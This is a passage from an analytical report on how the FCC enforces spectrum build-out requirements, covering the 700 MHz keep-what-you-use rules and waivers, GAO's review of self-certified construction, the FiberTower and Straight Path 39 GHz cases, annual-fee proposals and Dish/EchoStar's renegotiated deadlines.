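Small carriers and the discount mobile company MetroPCS objected to the rules in September 2007, before the auction. The FCC answered on March 1, 2013, about fifteen weeks before the first deadline.

The Blooston Rural Carriers, a group of small companies, wanted B-block licensees to be able to choose a population target instead of a land target. They analyzed nine licenses for which they considered the land targets impractical. The FCC replied that difficulties with nine of 734 licenses did not discredit the rule. Companies in that position could seek waivers, but not solely because of low population density.

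MetroPCS asked the FCC to leave out bodies of water, historic districts and postal zones with fewer than five people per square mile. Blooston asked it to leave out tribal land if the tribe had refused access despite a good-faith effort. The FCC rejected both requests. It said the rule was meant to bring service to remote places, that vessels near shore could also use coverage, and that companies might try less hard to win a tribe's consent if they could exclude its land. The Rural Telecommunications Group thought the C-block rule was too easy and wanted land targets there as well. The FCC kept the population targets because it expected companies to build regional or national networks on such large licenses.

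MetroPCS also proposed that a licensee lose its rights to an unserved area only when another company submitted a credible application for them and made a substantial payment. Otherwise, it warned, the spectrum there might go unused after returning to the FCC. The FCC thought the proposal would weaken the incentive to build before the deadline.

Blooston also argued that the FCC had no basis for a fine, because a licensee that missed a target broke no rule and merely chose to give up its license for the land. The FCC answered that coverage is a duty, because licensees "shall" provide it. Without a fine, a company can treat the target as optional wherever it doesn't value the license, as in the ranchland example.

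### Why A-block companies could not get phones

By 2013 many A- and B-block licensees had asked for more time, and their main reason was a shortage of phones.

The A block consists of two separate frequency ranges, each just above frequencies where high-power transmission was allowed. Television stations on channel 51, below the lower range, could transmit at up to 1,000 kilowatts, and E-block licensees, below the upper range, could transmit at up to 50 kilowatts. To protect television reception, the FCC barred A-block transmitters from zones around the channel 51 stations.

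Manufacturers build phones to standards that set which frequencies a phone can use. In November 2007 the industry's standards body introduced Band Class 12, which covered the A block, the B block and the lower C block. The FCC had sold the lower C block in earlier auctions, and it is separate from the upper C block that Verizon bought in 2008. After the 2008 auction, Motorola proposed a narrower standard, Band Class 17, which left out the A block. Motorola said the change would protect phones from the strong signals on channel 51 and the D and E blocks. AT&T, the largest holder of B and lower C licenses, used Band Class 17.

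An AT&T customer therefore could not switch to an A-block carrier without buying a new phone, and an A-block carrier's customers could not roam on AT&T's new network. Telecompetitor's *FCC's A-Block Deadline Extension* reports that small carriers had trouble buying phones at reasonable prices because they ordered so few. U.S. Cellular built a Band 12 network anyway, but Cox abandoned its plans.

Four A-block licensees asked the FCC in September 2009 to require phones that worked across the lower band. The FCC opened a proceeding in 2012, and both sides submitted tests. AT&T and Qualcomm argued that a channel 51 signal could mix with a Band 12 phone's own transmission and create interference on the frequencies the phone used to receive. The FCC found this unlikely because it would happen only if the television signal was very strong while the phone was transmitting at full power and using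 certain frequencies. By one estimate, only eight of the 26 full-power stations in the continental United States could produce a strong enough signal, and only within 450 meters of the tower. The FCC also gave Qualcomm's test less weight because it used an amplifier transmitting at 1930 MHz, far above the band in dispute. But it agreed with AT&T that E-block transmitters running at full power would probably cause harmful interference.

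### The 2013 settlement and its deadlines

The companies reached a settlement on September 10, 2013. Dish accepted lower power on its E-block licenses in return for easier build-out terms. AT&T promised to upgrade its network within about two years so that it could serve both kinds of phone, and to let compatible Band 12 phones roam on it. AT&T also promised that Band 12 would be supported by half of the new device models it introduced for the band in the year after the upgrade, three quarters the next year, and all of them after that.

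The FCC approved the settlement in October and proposed to write AT&T's promises into its licenses. AT&T would take on an access duty more than five years after the auction, too late to lower its bid to account for the cost. It also gained from the deal, because the lower E-block power protected its own network.

The FCC moved the first deadline for all A- and B-block licensees to December 13, 2016. An earlier extension had given A-block licensees only six more months. The FCC excused some A-block licensees from the first deadline entirely because they had to protect channel 51. They qualified if the area within 108 kilometers of a channel 51 station covered at least 30 percent of the land in their license area or more than two thirds of its population. The final deadline stayed at June 13, 2019.

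The phone shortage was a good reason for an extension, because the industry created Band 17 after the auction and bidders could not have allowed for it. Channel 51 was a weaker reason, because bidders could see that it was next to the A block, and some of them probably paid less as a result. If so, comparing A-block and C-block prices understates what the open-device rule cost. The FCC also gave the extension to AT&T's B-block licenses, although AT&T's phones had always worked on that block.

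The new dates made the penalty for missing the first deadline much harsher. The penalty was a two-year cut in the license term, which would move the final deadline to June 2017, only six months after the new first deadline. A company that had not covered 35 percent of the land in its license area by December 2016 would have to cover 70 percent by the following June or lose the areas it did not serve.

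### Waivers for Alaska and Montana

AT&T bought a B-block license in northern and interior Alaska in 2014. The license area is 376,863 square miles, 28 percent larger than Texas, with less than 1 percent of Texas's population. Two months before the December 2016 deadline, AT&T asked for targets based on population instead of land area. By late December it reported serving at least 70 percent of the people, while its opponents estimated that about 90 percent of the land had no service.

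FCC staff granted the request in January 2017, and the commissioners upheld that decision in the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2018). AT&T had to cover 70 percent of the population by the December 2016 deadline, 75 percent by June 2019 and 80 percent by June 2020, and hold that level for five years. If it failed, it would keep its license only for the areas it had served in June 2017. It also had to negotiate in good faith with anyone who wanted to buy or lease the frequencies in areas it did not serve.

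The Rural Wireless Association, which represents carriers with fewer than 100,000 subscribers each, opposed the waiver. It said the FCC had deliberately rejected population targets for the B block, and that the waiver let AT&T keep other companies out of areas it was not serving. The FCC answered that this license was larger than eight of the twelve C-block regions, for which it had chosen population targets. That is a strong argument for a different target. The FCC's other argument, that enforcing the rule could delay service, is weaker, because AT&T would have kept every place it already served and could have applied for the rest after 30 days if nobody else wanted it.

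AT&T told the FCC in 2017 that it had met the first land target on its three other B-block licenses in Alaska. According to the Rural Wireless Association, AT&T later found errors in its construction filing for an Alaska license and asked the FCC to retroactively change the target to one based on population. The association also disagreed with the FCC's decision on that request.

Other waivers helped companies that had bought unbuilt licenses shortly before the deadline. Bresnan, a subsidiary of the cable company Charter, held three licenses for eight years without trying to build, the association said in *RWA Continues to Challenge Wireless Bureau Decision Allowing Spectrum Warehousing*. Bresnan then agreed to sell them to T-Mobile if the FCC granted a waiver. Inside Towers reported that the licenses covered parts of Montana and Wyoming. The FCC granted the waiver and upheld it in December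 2017.

T-Mobile had itself been the seller in a similar case. It held an Alaska license for seven and a half years without starting construction, then sold it less than six months before the first deadline, according to the Rural Wireless Association's *RWA Disagrees with FCC on AT&T and AWN/GCI Waiver Decisions*. The buyer, a subsidiary of the Alaskan company GCI, also got a waiver.

These waivers gave the buyers extra time that the FCC's rules on extensions would have denied them. A waiver can also reward the seller, because a company that sells on condition of a waiver can charge more for a license with extra years to build. The association feared that other companies would also leave licenses idle and sell them just before the deadline. The best argument for the waivers is that T-Mobile and GCI were more likely to build than the companies they bought from.

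FCC staff denied Thomas Kurian, who held an E-block license in Guam, both a waiver and five more years to meet the first target (*Request for Waiver of Section 27.14(g)*, 2017). They also refused a request for population targets from Bluesky, a carrier in American Samoa. The FCC later explained that Bluesky's licenses covered only about 551 square miles, so its problems were much smaller than AT&T's. The FCC's *700 MHz* page also lists a 2019 denial of a construction waiver to Smith Bagley. AT&T, T-Mobile and GCI got relief that these three smaller licensees did not. The cases are too few and too different to prove favoritism, but they suggest that the FCC gives more weight to a promise to build when it comes from a company with an established network.

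### What the FCC took back

The FCC published its procedures for keep-what-you-use in early 2019. A licensee that had missed its target still had to file the usual construction report. The public could comment on the report, and FCC staff would review it and could ask for more evidence. A licensee that fell short also had to submit a map of the places it served, which became its new license area. A licensee that filed nothing and did not respond to a warning within 30 days lost the whole license, including the places it served.

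Whether a licensee met its coverage requirement depended partly on its own assumptions. In 2013 the FCC refused to set a single test of adequate signal strength because companies would use different technologies. Each licensee could choose its own model for estimating coverage but had to disclose it.

On June 12, 2019, the FCC announced that it would relicense areas in four markets: all of the Dallam market in Texas, parts of two markets in North Dakota, and part of the Gulf of Mexico, according to Telecommunications Law Professionals' *WTB Releases Public Notice of Filing Window for 700 MHz Spectrum* (2019). The general deadline was still a day away, so these licensees had probably missed both the first target and the shortened deadline of June 2017. Nobody could apply for the areas until August 12, 2019, 26 months after the shortened deadline, so MetroPCS had been right to worry about areas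 sitting idle.

The same law firm reported in *WTB Announces 700 MHz Relicensing Window Results and Upcoming Dates* (2019) that only three companies applied in the first 30 days. AT&T filed three acceptable applications, and T-Mobile and Chevron filed one each. AT&T and T-Mobile both wanted the Dallam market, and the FCC gave them 60 days to settle before it would hold an auction. Chevron presumably wanted the Gulf, where oil companies need communications for their platforms.

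The FCC hoped that keep-what-you-use would open unserved land to companies that served rural customers, but no small rural carrier was among these applicants. The requirement to cover all of the new area within a year may have deterred some of them. In the ranchland example, a company that took over all 6,600 square miles would need 33 towers in a year to reach about 24,000 people. But an applicant could ask for a smaller area, so the low number of applications suggests that few companies expected to profit from serving this land.

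The four markets are an incomplete count of failures because the FCC still had to review the reports due after the June 2019 deadline. It is unclear how many of the 910 A- and B-block licenses reached 70 percent. The rule did transfer license rights for some areas to new holders, which the FCC's older, all-or-nothing penalties could not do without cutting off existing customers.

### Verizon's C-block licenses

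The 2013 extensions did not cover the upper C block, which had its own equipment standard and was not part of the Band 12 dispute. Verizon had launched its network in the block two and a half years before the first deadline. By June 2019 it held nine of the block's twelve licenses, including two it had not won at the auction. It very likely met the population targets on the mainland, where the targets matched how a national carrier would build anyway.

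Verizon needed a waiver for the Gulf of Mexico because the coverage targets were based on population, and the Gulf has no permanent residents. It had agreed to buy the license in late 2012 from Small Ventures, a company that had not begun service. In the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2013), agency staff let Verizon count offshore platforms instead of people, with the same targets of 40 and 75 percent. Verizon planned to serve the waters near the coast from towers on land. It had 60 days to apply to lease the rest of the license area to a company in its rural partnership program, or it would lose that part of the license. Nobody opposed the waiver.

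### The terms for the 2027 auction

In July 2026 the FCC adopted rules for the upper C-band, frequencies around 4,000 MHz that satellite companies now use. The band is unrelated to the C block. Bidding on its 3,248 licenses is due to begin on April 27, 2027. The FCC's *Upper C-band (3.98–4.2 GHz)* (2026) describes the build-out terms as "more forward-leaning" than those for the neighboring lower C-band. The coverage targets below come from LexBlog's *FCC Adopts Upper C-Band Auction Framework, Seeks Comment on Bidding Procedures* (2026), and the penalties from Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Adopts Upper C-Band Transition Order* (2026).

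| | 700 MHz A and B blocks, 2007 rules | Upper C-band, 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| First target | 35 percent of land in four years | 45 percent of people in two years |
| Final target | 70 percent of land in ten years | 80 percent of people in six years |
| Penalty for missing the first target | Final deadline two years sooner | Final deadline one year sooner |
| Penalty for missing the final target | Loss of unserved land | Loss of the license for that area |

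The two- and six-year periods start on the date by which current users must clear the frequencies in each area. Winning bidders can start service in December 2030 in the 75 largest markets and in July 2031 elsewhere (Forrester 2026, *FCC*). The first deadlines therefore fall around the end of 2032, more than five years after the auction. This avoids a problem that A-block companies faced when their construction periods ran while television stations still occupied neighboring channel 51.

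The new deadlines fall sooner after the frequencies are cleared, but the targets require much less rural coverage. On the ranchland license, a company could reach 80 percent of the people by covering 21 percent of the land. Population targets make more sense at these higher frequencies than at 700 MHz because the signals fade over shorter distances, so covering ranchland would take many more towers.

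The final penalty in the upper C-band is harsher than keep-what-you-use, but the FCC may find it harder to impose. At 700 MHz, the FCC could take back unserved areas without disconnecting anybody. If an upper C-band licensee covers 79 percent of an area's population at the final deadline, the FCC will have to either end those people's service on the licensed frequencies or grant a waiver.

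## Self-certified construction and the 39 GHz licenses

GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2014) examined how the FCC enforces build-out requirements through companies' own filings, known as self-certification. The auditors studied license records for five of about 45 wireless services and interviewed 28 companies, trade associations and experts. They concluded that the FCC had followed its own procedures, and they made no recommendations. However, they compared the FCC's records only with its rules and did not inspect the rooftop equipment. One of the five services used frequencies around 39 gigahertz (GHz), and the later history of two companies with licenses there casts doubt on the records.

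### What GAO counted

Companies met the requirement on 75 percent of the licenses and asked for more time on 9 percent. The FCC granted 74 percent of those requests. These rates differed widely between services.

| Service | Licenses with a requirement | Met | Terminated for missing it | Extension sought | Requests granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone (broadband PCS) | 3,558 | 88% | 2% | 5% | 42% |
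| 220 MHz paging and two-way radio | 963 | 19% | 55% | 50% | 54% |
| 39 GHz | 1,672 | 50% | 29% | 100% | 83% |
| Fixed microwave | 10,478 | 60% | 21% | under 1% | 61% |
| Private business radio | 9,546 | 96% | 3% | under 1% | 96% |

The FCC auctioned the licenses in the top three rows. It gave out the others without an auction, usually for a company's own radio system at particular sites. These unauctioned licenses make up three quarters of the total, and companies almost never need an extension on them. One microwave company told GAO that it has 18 months to build but usually does so within two to four. Companies sought extensions on 38 percent of the auctioned licenses and met the requirement on 67 percent.

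A single company can also shift these percentages. One licensee held 1,955 of the 2,179 fixed microwave licenses that the FCC terminated. GAO chose the five services for variety, so the 75 percent figure is not an estimate for all 45 services.

Signals at 39 GHz carry a lot of data over short distances. Companies used them mostly for backhaul, the links that connect cell towers to the rest of a network. Companies met the construction requirement on 839 of the 1,672 licenses that had one. The FCC terminated 489, holders gave up 308 on or before the deadline, 23 expired, and 13 had filings awaiting FCC review. All 1,672 had at least one extension request. According to CommLawBlog's *FCC Rejects FiberTower's Effort to Keep Auctioned Licenses* (2013), nearly all companies with area-wide licenses in this and similar bands struggled to meet their requirements, because suitable equipment was scarce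 and markets did not develop as expected.

### What a "met" license proves

The FCC does not send anyone to check that a company has built the system it reports. When the report is for a site-based license, the FCC's database accepts it automatically. Of the licenses that GAO counted as having met their requirements, 79 percent were site-based. For an auctioned license, FCC staff review the company's maps and supporting documents and can ask for more.

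A "met" entry therefore shows only that the company reported construction and the FCC accepted the report, not that the equipment existed, carried anyone's traffic, or was still there a month later. FCC rules do forbid false statements, and competitors can challenge the notices because they are public. Several of GAO's interviewees thought this transparency made self-certification effective, and a few thought nothing else was feasible with so many licenses. But a challenger would have to visit the sites and would need a reason to do so.

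GAO's interviews cannot make up for the missing inspections. GAO spoke to ten license holders, nine associations and nine experts, chosen partly on the recommendation of other interviewees, and warned readers not to generalize from their views. All ten license holders supported build-out requirements, but they had good reason to, since they could satisfy the requirements with their own paperwork. Only one of the nine experts supported the requirements without reservation. Most of the license holders also said the requirements prevented warehousing, but they were unlikely to admit to warehousing spectrum themselves.

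GAO also reported that companies met the requirement on 63 percent of the 39 GHz licenses for which the FCC granted every extension request, and on none of the 345 for which it denied a request. The FCC is more likely to refuse a company that has built nothing, so this does not prove that extensions lead to construction. All 345 licenses probably belonged to FiberTower, which had filed 345 extension requests for 39 GHz licenses of the auctioned type.

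### FiberTower and the meaning of "substantial service"

FiberTower sold backhaul to mobile carriers and public agencies. In a 2006 merger, it acquired more than 700 licenses at 24 and 39 GHz, which covered most of the continental United States. To keep them, it had to provide "substantial service", which the FCC defined as service that is "sound, favorable, and substantially above a level of mediocre service". The FCC had avoided a fixed quota because companies might use these frequencies in very different ways. It did name some showings that would always be enough, including four working links per million people, so a company could meet that test with two links in an area of 500,000 people.

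In 2008 FCC staff extended the deadline on the 39 GHz licenses to June 1, 2012, and warned FiberTower that it would have to build something in each area. FiberTower asked for another extension or a waiver in May 2012, and filed for bankruptcy that July. In November the staff terminated 689 licenses and left ten in place because they found some construction on them.

FiberTower argued that it had invested in new technology, bought equipment and offered its spectrum for lease. The FCC answered that these steps were preparation, not service. FiberTower also blamed a weak market and a lack of usable equipment. The FCC replied that demand for mobile data, and with it for backhaul, had grown explosively since 2008, so the company's failure to build was a voluntary business decision. CommLawBlog called the outcome harsh, because FiberTower had been one of the more commercially successful companies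 in these bands.

In *FiberTower Spectrum Holdings, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (2015), the D.C. Circuit partly reversed the FCC. The court agreed that a company cannot show substantial service without building anything. It refused to consider whether this requirement conflicted with the auction law's aim of promoting investment, because FiberTower had not made that argument to the FCC. But it set aside 42 of the license terminations because FiberTower had reported construction on those licenses, such as one link at a school in Kansas City, Missouri, and the FCC had ruled as if no such reports existed. The court also set aside the FCC's refusal to grant an extension and a waiver, so that the agency could decide again on correct facts.

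The FCC's orders overlooked what the company had written in its filings, a more basic mistake than failing to inspect sites. The court did not find that the 42 areas had substantial service, or even that the links were real.

### How terminated licenses came back

A bankruptcy court barred the FCC in September 2012 from giving FiberTower's licenses to another company, so terminating them did not free the spectrum for anyone else. That order was still in force more than five years later. The FCC reinstated the 42 licenses in August 2015 and asked for details of the construction. FiberTower replied that October, and its construction reports were still pending in January 2018.

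By then the licenses were worth far more. The FCC had opened the 39 GHz band to mobile service in 2016, and carriers wanted it for fifth-generation (5G) networks. AT&T agreed in January 2017 to buy FiberTower, including its claims to the terminated licenses. A year later the FCC settled with FiberTower. The FCC's *Order on Remand and Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2018) sets out the terms. FiberTower gave up all its 24 GHz licenses and some at 39 GHz, dropped its litigation, and agreed to pay the Treasury $27 million. The FCC waived the 2012 deadline for the remaining 39 GHz licenses and gave them the same deadline as other companies in the band, June 1, 2024.

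An analyst quoted in FierceWireless' *AT&T to lose hundreds of 5G millimeter wave spectrum licenses* said that AT&T received around 479 licenses at 39 GHz. FiberTower had held 635 licenses in that band, by the FCC's (2014) count, and the agency had terminated 595 of them. That left 40, so at least 439 of the licenses AT&T received must have been among those terminated in 2012, nearly two thirds of the original 689.

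The FCC said it granted the waiver because the settlement cleared the 24 GHz band for a new auction, ended years of litigation, and addressed concerns about "undue enrichment" through the $27 million payment. That payment was 13 percent of the $207 million that AT&T (2018) reported as its purchase price for FiberTower. The Competitive Carriers Association, which represents smaller mobile companies, called the result a windfall for both FiberTower and AT&T and wanted the FCC to auction the licenses again. Commissioner Clyburn (2018) objected that the chairman had refused her request for a vote of the full Commission on the transfer.

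The FCC had won the main legal point in 2015, which makes its concessions harder to justify. It could have ruled again on the 42 licenses and the waiver request, and then asked the bankruptcy court to lift its order. That would have taken longer and might have led to another appeal while the frequencies stayed idle. The settlement still left FiberTower's owners better off than if they had accepted termination in 2012.

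### Straight Path's missing equipment

Straight Path Communications was a publicly traded company whose main assets were about 1,000 licenses at 28 and 39 GHz. It had received them in 2013 and 2014 from companies in the IDT group. In November 2015 an anonymous report, published under the name Sinclair Upton Research, accused Straight Path of fraud, alleging that the systems described in most of its 39 GHz construction filings had never been built. The report's title included the company's stock symbol, so the author was evidently writing for investors.

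Straight Path hired the law firm Morgan Lewis to investigate. Interviews and documents from the time indicated that workers had installed equipment at the original locations. But the lawyers concluded that the equipment had probably stayed at each location only briefly, and they found no sign that any of it was still there. Straight Path published these findings in July 2016, and the FCC sent its first questions two months later.

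The company argued that its filings had satisfied the substantial service rule and that the FCC had accepted them. It also argued that 39 GHz licenses were exempt from the rules that end a license when service stops. If it was right on both points, a company could install equipment, file its notice, remove the equipment and keep the license until the next renewal. The case ended in a settlement, so the FCC never ruled on these arguments.

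The terms appear in the FCC's *In the Matter of Straight Path Communications Inc* (2017):

- Straight Path would pay $15 million over nine months and surrender 196 licenses.
- It would apply within twelve months to sell the rest to an unrelated buyer, and give the Treasury 20 percent of the proceeds.
- If it missed that deadline, it would owe another $85 million or have to return the unsold licenses.

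For FCC enforcement purposes, the company admitted the facts stated in the decree. These included its lawyers' conclusions and the existence of the fraud allegations, but the company did not admit that the allegations were true.

The two cases change how GAO's figures for 39 GHz should be read. All of the deadlines in GAO's sample had passed by the end of 2012, and in 2018 the FCC described Straight Path as holding most of the band's licenses apart from FiberTower's. Straight Path therefore probably later held many of the 839 licenses that GAO counted as having met their requirements. Most of the 489 it counted as terminated probably belonged to FiberTower, which later recovered many of its licenses. GAO interviewed ten license holders, including IDT Spectrum, one of the companies that had passed licenses to Straight Path.

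### What Straight Path's owners kept

On the day of the settlement, Pressman (2017) reported in Fortune's *Bidding War Could Erupt for This Tiny Airwave Holder After FCC Deal* that the settlement could lead to a sale of Straight Path. The company's chief executive said the agreement had cleared the way to "maximize shareholder value", according to Next TV's *Straight Path Settles With FCC*. Verizon outbid AT&T and signed an agreement to buy the company that May. FCC staff approved the transfer in January 2018. The Competitive Carriers Association challenged the approval, but the full Commission dismissed the challenge in *Application of Verizon Communications Inc. and Straight Path Communications, Inc* (2018).

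The FCC (2018) announced on February 28 that the two companies had paid the Treasury $614.3 million, which it called the largest civil penalty ever to resolve one of its investigations. If that payment was 20 percent of the proceeds, the licenses brought in $3,071.5 million. The decree had excluded a fixed $50 million from the calculation for the company's other assets.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Implied price of the whole company | $3,121.5 million |
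| 20 percent of the license proceeds | −$614.3 million |
| Initial penalty | −$15.0 million |
| Left before taxes, debts and other costs | $2,492.2 million |

The owners thus kept about 80 percent of the price. They had also lost the 196 surrendered licenses, roughly a fifth of the total. If those were worth as much on average as the others, the owners ended up with about 64 percent of what the full set would have sold for.

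If the FCC had terminated all the licenses and auctioned them again at the same price, the Treasury would have received over $2.4 billion more. But termination would have risked the kind of litigation that tied up FiberTower's licenses for years, and Straight Path could have argued that the FCC had approved its filings. The settlement allowed Verizon to acquire the licenses thirteen months later.

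### Whether the penalty deters

Wireless Estimator's *FCC fines Straight Path $100 million for failing to deploy wireless service* reported that the FCC's enforcement chief had condemned "squatting" on spectrum. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, who was also one of GAO's nine experts, praised the case as vigorous enforcement. Public Knowledge inaccurately described the settlement as a $100 million payment that returned the licenses to the FCC. Of that sum, $85 million never came due, and Straight Path sold about four fifths of its licenses. However, its penalty, a share of the sale proceeds, turned out to be much larger than $100 million.

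In a simple example of how such terms affect the next company's decision, the company holds licenses that will sell for $100 million in a few years. Building and running a real network until then would lose $30 million, while installing equipment for a few days and filing a notice would cost $1 million. The penalty in the fourth row follows the Straight Path terms: the company surrenders a fifth of the licenses and pays the Treasury 20 percent of the proceeds from selling the rest.

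| What the company does | Result for its owners |
|---|---|
| Builds a real network | $70 million |
| Returns the licenses | 0 |
| Installs equipment briefly and escapes notice | $99 million |
| Does the same, is caught and settles | $63 million |
| Does the same, is caught and loses the licenses | −$1 million |

If the company expects a settlement, the brief installation is more profitable than a real network unless the chance of being caught exceeds 81 percent. If it expects to lose the licenses, the threshold falls to 29 percent. If a real network is too expensive, the company's honest alternative is to return the licenses for nothing, so it would gain from the brief installation even if it were certain to be caught and to settle.

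Taking a share of the sale was still better than a fixed fine, because a percentage grows with the gain and nobody could have known years earlier how valuable the licenses would become. The initial $15 million was less than half a percent of the sale price. But 20 percent is too low when detection depends on an outsider. Investors had a reason to examine Straight Path's filings because its stock traded publicly. A private company with the same licenses might never have attracted such a report.

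The harm to phone users may have been small. If equipment was as scarce as the companies claimed, hardly anyone else could have used the frequencies before 5G. In that case, taxpayers bore the main loss, because the FCC's 2016 decision helped raise the value of the licenses, and most of that gain went to companies that had built little.

### Checks, sharing and subsidies

GAO's interviewees proposed both improvements to build-out requirements and alternatives to them. Six of the 28 wanted more visible enforcement, such as spot checks. Spot checks need not be expensive. If one in ten construction notices were false, inspecting 30 random sites would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false notice. The FCC allowed public comment on coverage reports for 700 MHz licenses, which is a smaller step because it leaves the checking to rivals.

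Others wanted clearer definitions of substantial service, or earlier advice on whether a planned network would qualify. Some thought termination was too harsh because a company that had built part of a network could lose its whole investment. They preferred a "use it or share it" rule, which would require a company that missed its requirement to let others lease or share the idle frequencies. That would have made FiberTower's spectrum available to others while its lawsuits continued.

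| Goal | Tools that interviewees thought might work better |
|---|---|
| Prompt service | Easier resale and leasing, competition, licenses that allow more uses, sharing |
| New kinds of service | Competition, licenses that allow more uses |
| Rural service | Smaller license areas, subsidies |
| No warehousing | Easier resale and leasing, sharing, annual fees |

Subsidies have the clearest advantage because the government can pay a company to serve a particular place that a general build-out target might miss. Resale is a weaker remedy for warehousing because, although it moved the 39 GHz licenses to carriers that planned to use them, it also rewarded the sellers for waiting.

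### Annual fees instead of deadlines

A few license holders told GAO that recurring fees could discourage warehousing, particularly for licenses that companies had received without an auction. The economic argument is that after an auction, a company can leave its spectrum idle without spending any more cash, whereas an annual fee makes it decide each year whether the license is still worth keeping. The government does not have to verify construction, because the fee is the same whether or not the company builds.

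A group of licenses with no profitable use today might have a one-in-ten chance of being worth $500 million in six years. At a discount rate of 8 percent, that chance is worth about $32 million now. The holder would pay an annual fee of up to $6.8 million to keep the licenses and would return them if the fee were higher. The government could then auction them after their prospects improved, and taxpayers would receive the gain. Under self-certification, the holder needs only a few days' worth of equipment to keep the same chance.

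Fees would also reduce auction revenue. If a license is worth $1 billion and carries a permanent fee of $40 million a year, bidders discounting at 8 percent will offer about $500 million. The Treasury would collect the rest over time through the fee, as long as someone was willing to hold the license.

A flat fee does less to change who holds a license than the basic argument suggests. A company that could sell its spectrum already gives up the sale price by keeping it. Any buyer would pay the same fee and lower its offer to match, so the fee does not make selling more attractive relative to holding. It mainly drives out companies that expect little from their licenses, and it gives the public part of the profit that companies make by waiting. Charging more for idle spectrum would give companies a stronger reason to build or sell, but the government would again need to know which spectrum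 was idle.

A flat fee also would not bring service to places where a network loses money. A company would pay it on the whole license and still build only in the profitable parts, which may be why GAO's interviewees proposed fees to discourage warehousing and subsidies to support rural service. The FCC had proposed spectrum fees at various times, including in its budget requests to Congress, but it had no legal authority to charge them when GAO reported in 2014.

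## Dish and EchoStar: build-out promises renegotiated until the spectrum was sold

FiberTower and Straight Path sold licenses on which they had built little, but Dish Network, a satellite television company, spent more than $13 billion on a mobile network between 2020 and 2025. It also persuaded the FCC several times to relax the company's construction deadlines. Dish became part of EchoStar, another satellite company, in a merger at the end of 2023. In 2025 EchoStar gave up on the network and agreed to sell many of its licenses to AT&T and SpaceX for about $42.6 billion.

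### Band rules and merger commitments

The FCC's rules for each band required Dish, like any license holder, to cover a share of the population. Dish made further build-out commitments in 2019, when T-Mobile was trying to buy Sprint and federal regulators wanted a new company to replace Sprint as the fourth national carrier. Bidders at an auction could account for the band rules but not for these commitments, which Dish made years later to help the merger through.

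| Licenses sold in 2025 | How Dish obtained them | Duty under the band's rules | Merger commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS-4, 40 megahertz | From two bankrupt satellite companies, 2012 | Cover 70 percent of people in each license area | 5G service; deadline of June 14, 2025 |
| H block, 10 megahertz | FCC auction | Cover 75 percent of people in each area | 5G service; deadline of June 14, 2025 |
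| Unpaired AWS-3, 5 to 15 megahertz | 2015 auction, through two companies it financed | Cover 75 percent of people in each area by October 27, 2025 | None |
| 600 MHz, 10 to 40 megahertz | FCC auction | Coverage deadlines | Part of the same bargain |
| 3.45 GHz, up to 40 megahertz | 2022 auction | Coverage deadlines, and a four-year limit on one company's holdings | None |

No auction price reflected the coverage requirement on AWS-4. The FCC had opened these frequencies to satellite phone service in the 1990s, and Dish acquired them from two bankrupt companies, DBSD and TerreStar. In March 2013, the FCC added the right to use them for an ordinary ground-based mobile network. Dish may have paid the bankrupt companies less because it expected future requirements, but it received no discount from the Treasury.

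Two companies, Northstar and SNR, bid in the AWS-3 auction as "very small businesses", which entitled them to 25 percent off, and won 702 of the 1,611 licenses sold. The Congressional Research Service reports that Dish had supplied about 98 percent of the money, owned 85 percent of each company and held contracts to manage their build-out. In August 2015 the FCC ruled that Dish controlled both companies and refused the discounts, worth about $3.3 billion. Northstar and SNR then defaulted on 197 licenses, on which they had bid about $3.4 billion, and paid $9.8 billion for the other 500 or so, roughly what they had planned to spend on all 702 with the discount.

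Spectrum that returns to the FCC can take years to auction again, as happened with the defaulted licenses, which included blocks in New York, Chicago and Boston. Litigation over the discounts lasted until 2023, and in March of that year Congress let the FCC's general authority to hold auctions lapse. The FCC scheduled new bidding for June 2026, more than eleven years after the first sale.

The licenses that Northstar and SNR kept ran for twelve years, so none would have expired before the second half of 2027. Their final construction deadline was October 2025, about two years earlier. The FCC usually moves up the final deadline as a penalty when a licensee misses an interim target, so the two companies had probably missed theirs.

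### What Dish offered for more time

| Year | What Dish or EchoStar received | What it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Easier terms on AWS-4 | A promise to make a minimum bid in the H-block auction |
| 2013 | Easier terms on its 700 MHz E-block licenses | Lower transmission power, to protect neighboring carriers |
| 2020 | New deadlines on AWS-4 and the H block | A national 5G network, with payments if it fell short |
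| 2024 | More time on some AWS-4, H-block and AWS-3 licenses | Faster and wider construction on others by the end of 2024 |
| 2026 | Permission to sell, and an end to its remaining duties on the licenses sold | A $2.4 billion fund for companies that had built its network |

In the 2013 bargain over AWS-4, the government accepted a delay in service in exchange for auction revenue. Dish was a natural buyer for the H block, which lies next to part of the AWS-4 band. If the H block was worth $1,400 million to Dish and the easier terms on AWS-4 were worth another $300 million, Dish would promise a bid of up to $1,700 million. The government would receive the extra money, while people waiting for service on AWS-4 would get nothing for the longer wait. Rivals also knew from the promise that one company was certain to bid the minimum, which could discourage anyone who valued the block less than Dish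 did.

The 2019 commitments were much broader. According to the FCC, Dish agreed to buy Boost Mobile, a prepaid brand, from Sprint and to become a "nationwide facilities-based competitor", meaning a carrier with its own network. The FCC normally lets a mobile licensee meet its build-out requirement with any service the rules allow, but Dish agreed that only 5G broadband would count for AWS-4 and the H block. It also promised not to sell its AWS-4 licenses for six years without the FCC's approval. The FCC wrote these terms into the licenses in September 2020. Dish separately committed to a federal court, under the Justice Department's antitrust settlement, to build a 5G network.

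T-Mobile and Sprint gained the most from this arrangement but did not bear its main risk, which was that Dish would fail. They completed their merger in 2020, and Dish's failure five years later did not undo it. Dish owed payments if it missed its targets, but those payments could not bring Sprint back as a separate competitor.

Dish reported in 2023 that it had met that year's national coverage milestone. This is the best evidence that it was building a real network, although covering people with a signal is easier than signing them up as customers. EchoStar had about 7.5 million wireless subscribers at the end of 2025. AT&T had about 120 million, including those it served through resellers, according to the FCC's order on the AT&T sale. Some of Boost's traffic ran over AT&T's cell sites under an existing agreement.

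In September 2024 EchoStar again asked for more time. It offered "accelerated and expanded" construction on some licenses by December 31, 2024 in return for later deadlines on others, and the FCC agreed. The agency was in a weak position to refuse. Its general auction authority had lapsed eighteen months earlier, so it could not have auctioned licenses it took back, and the defaulted AWS-3 licenses were already unused. A refusal might also have ended the attempt to create a fourth carrier.

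### The 2025 inquiries

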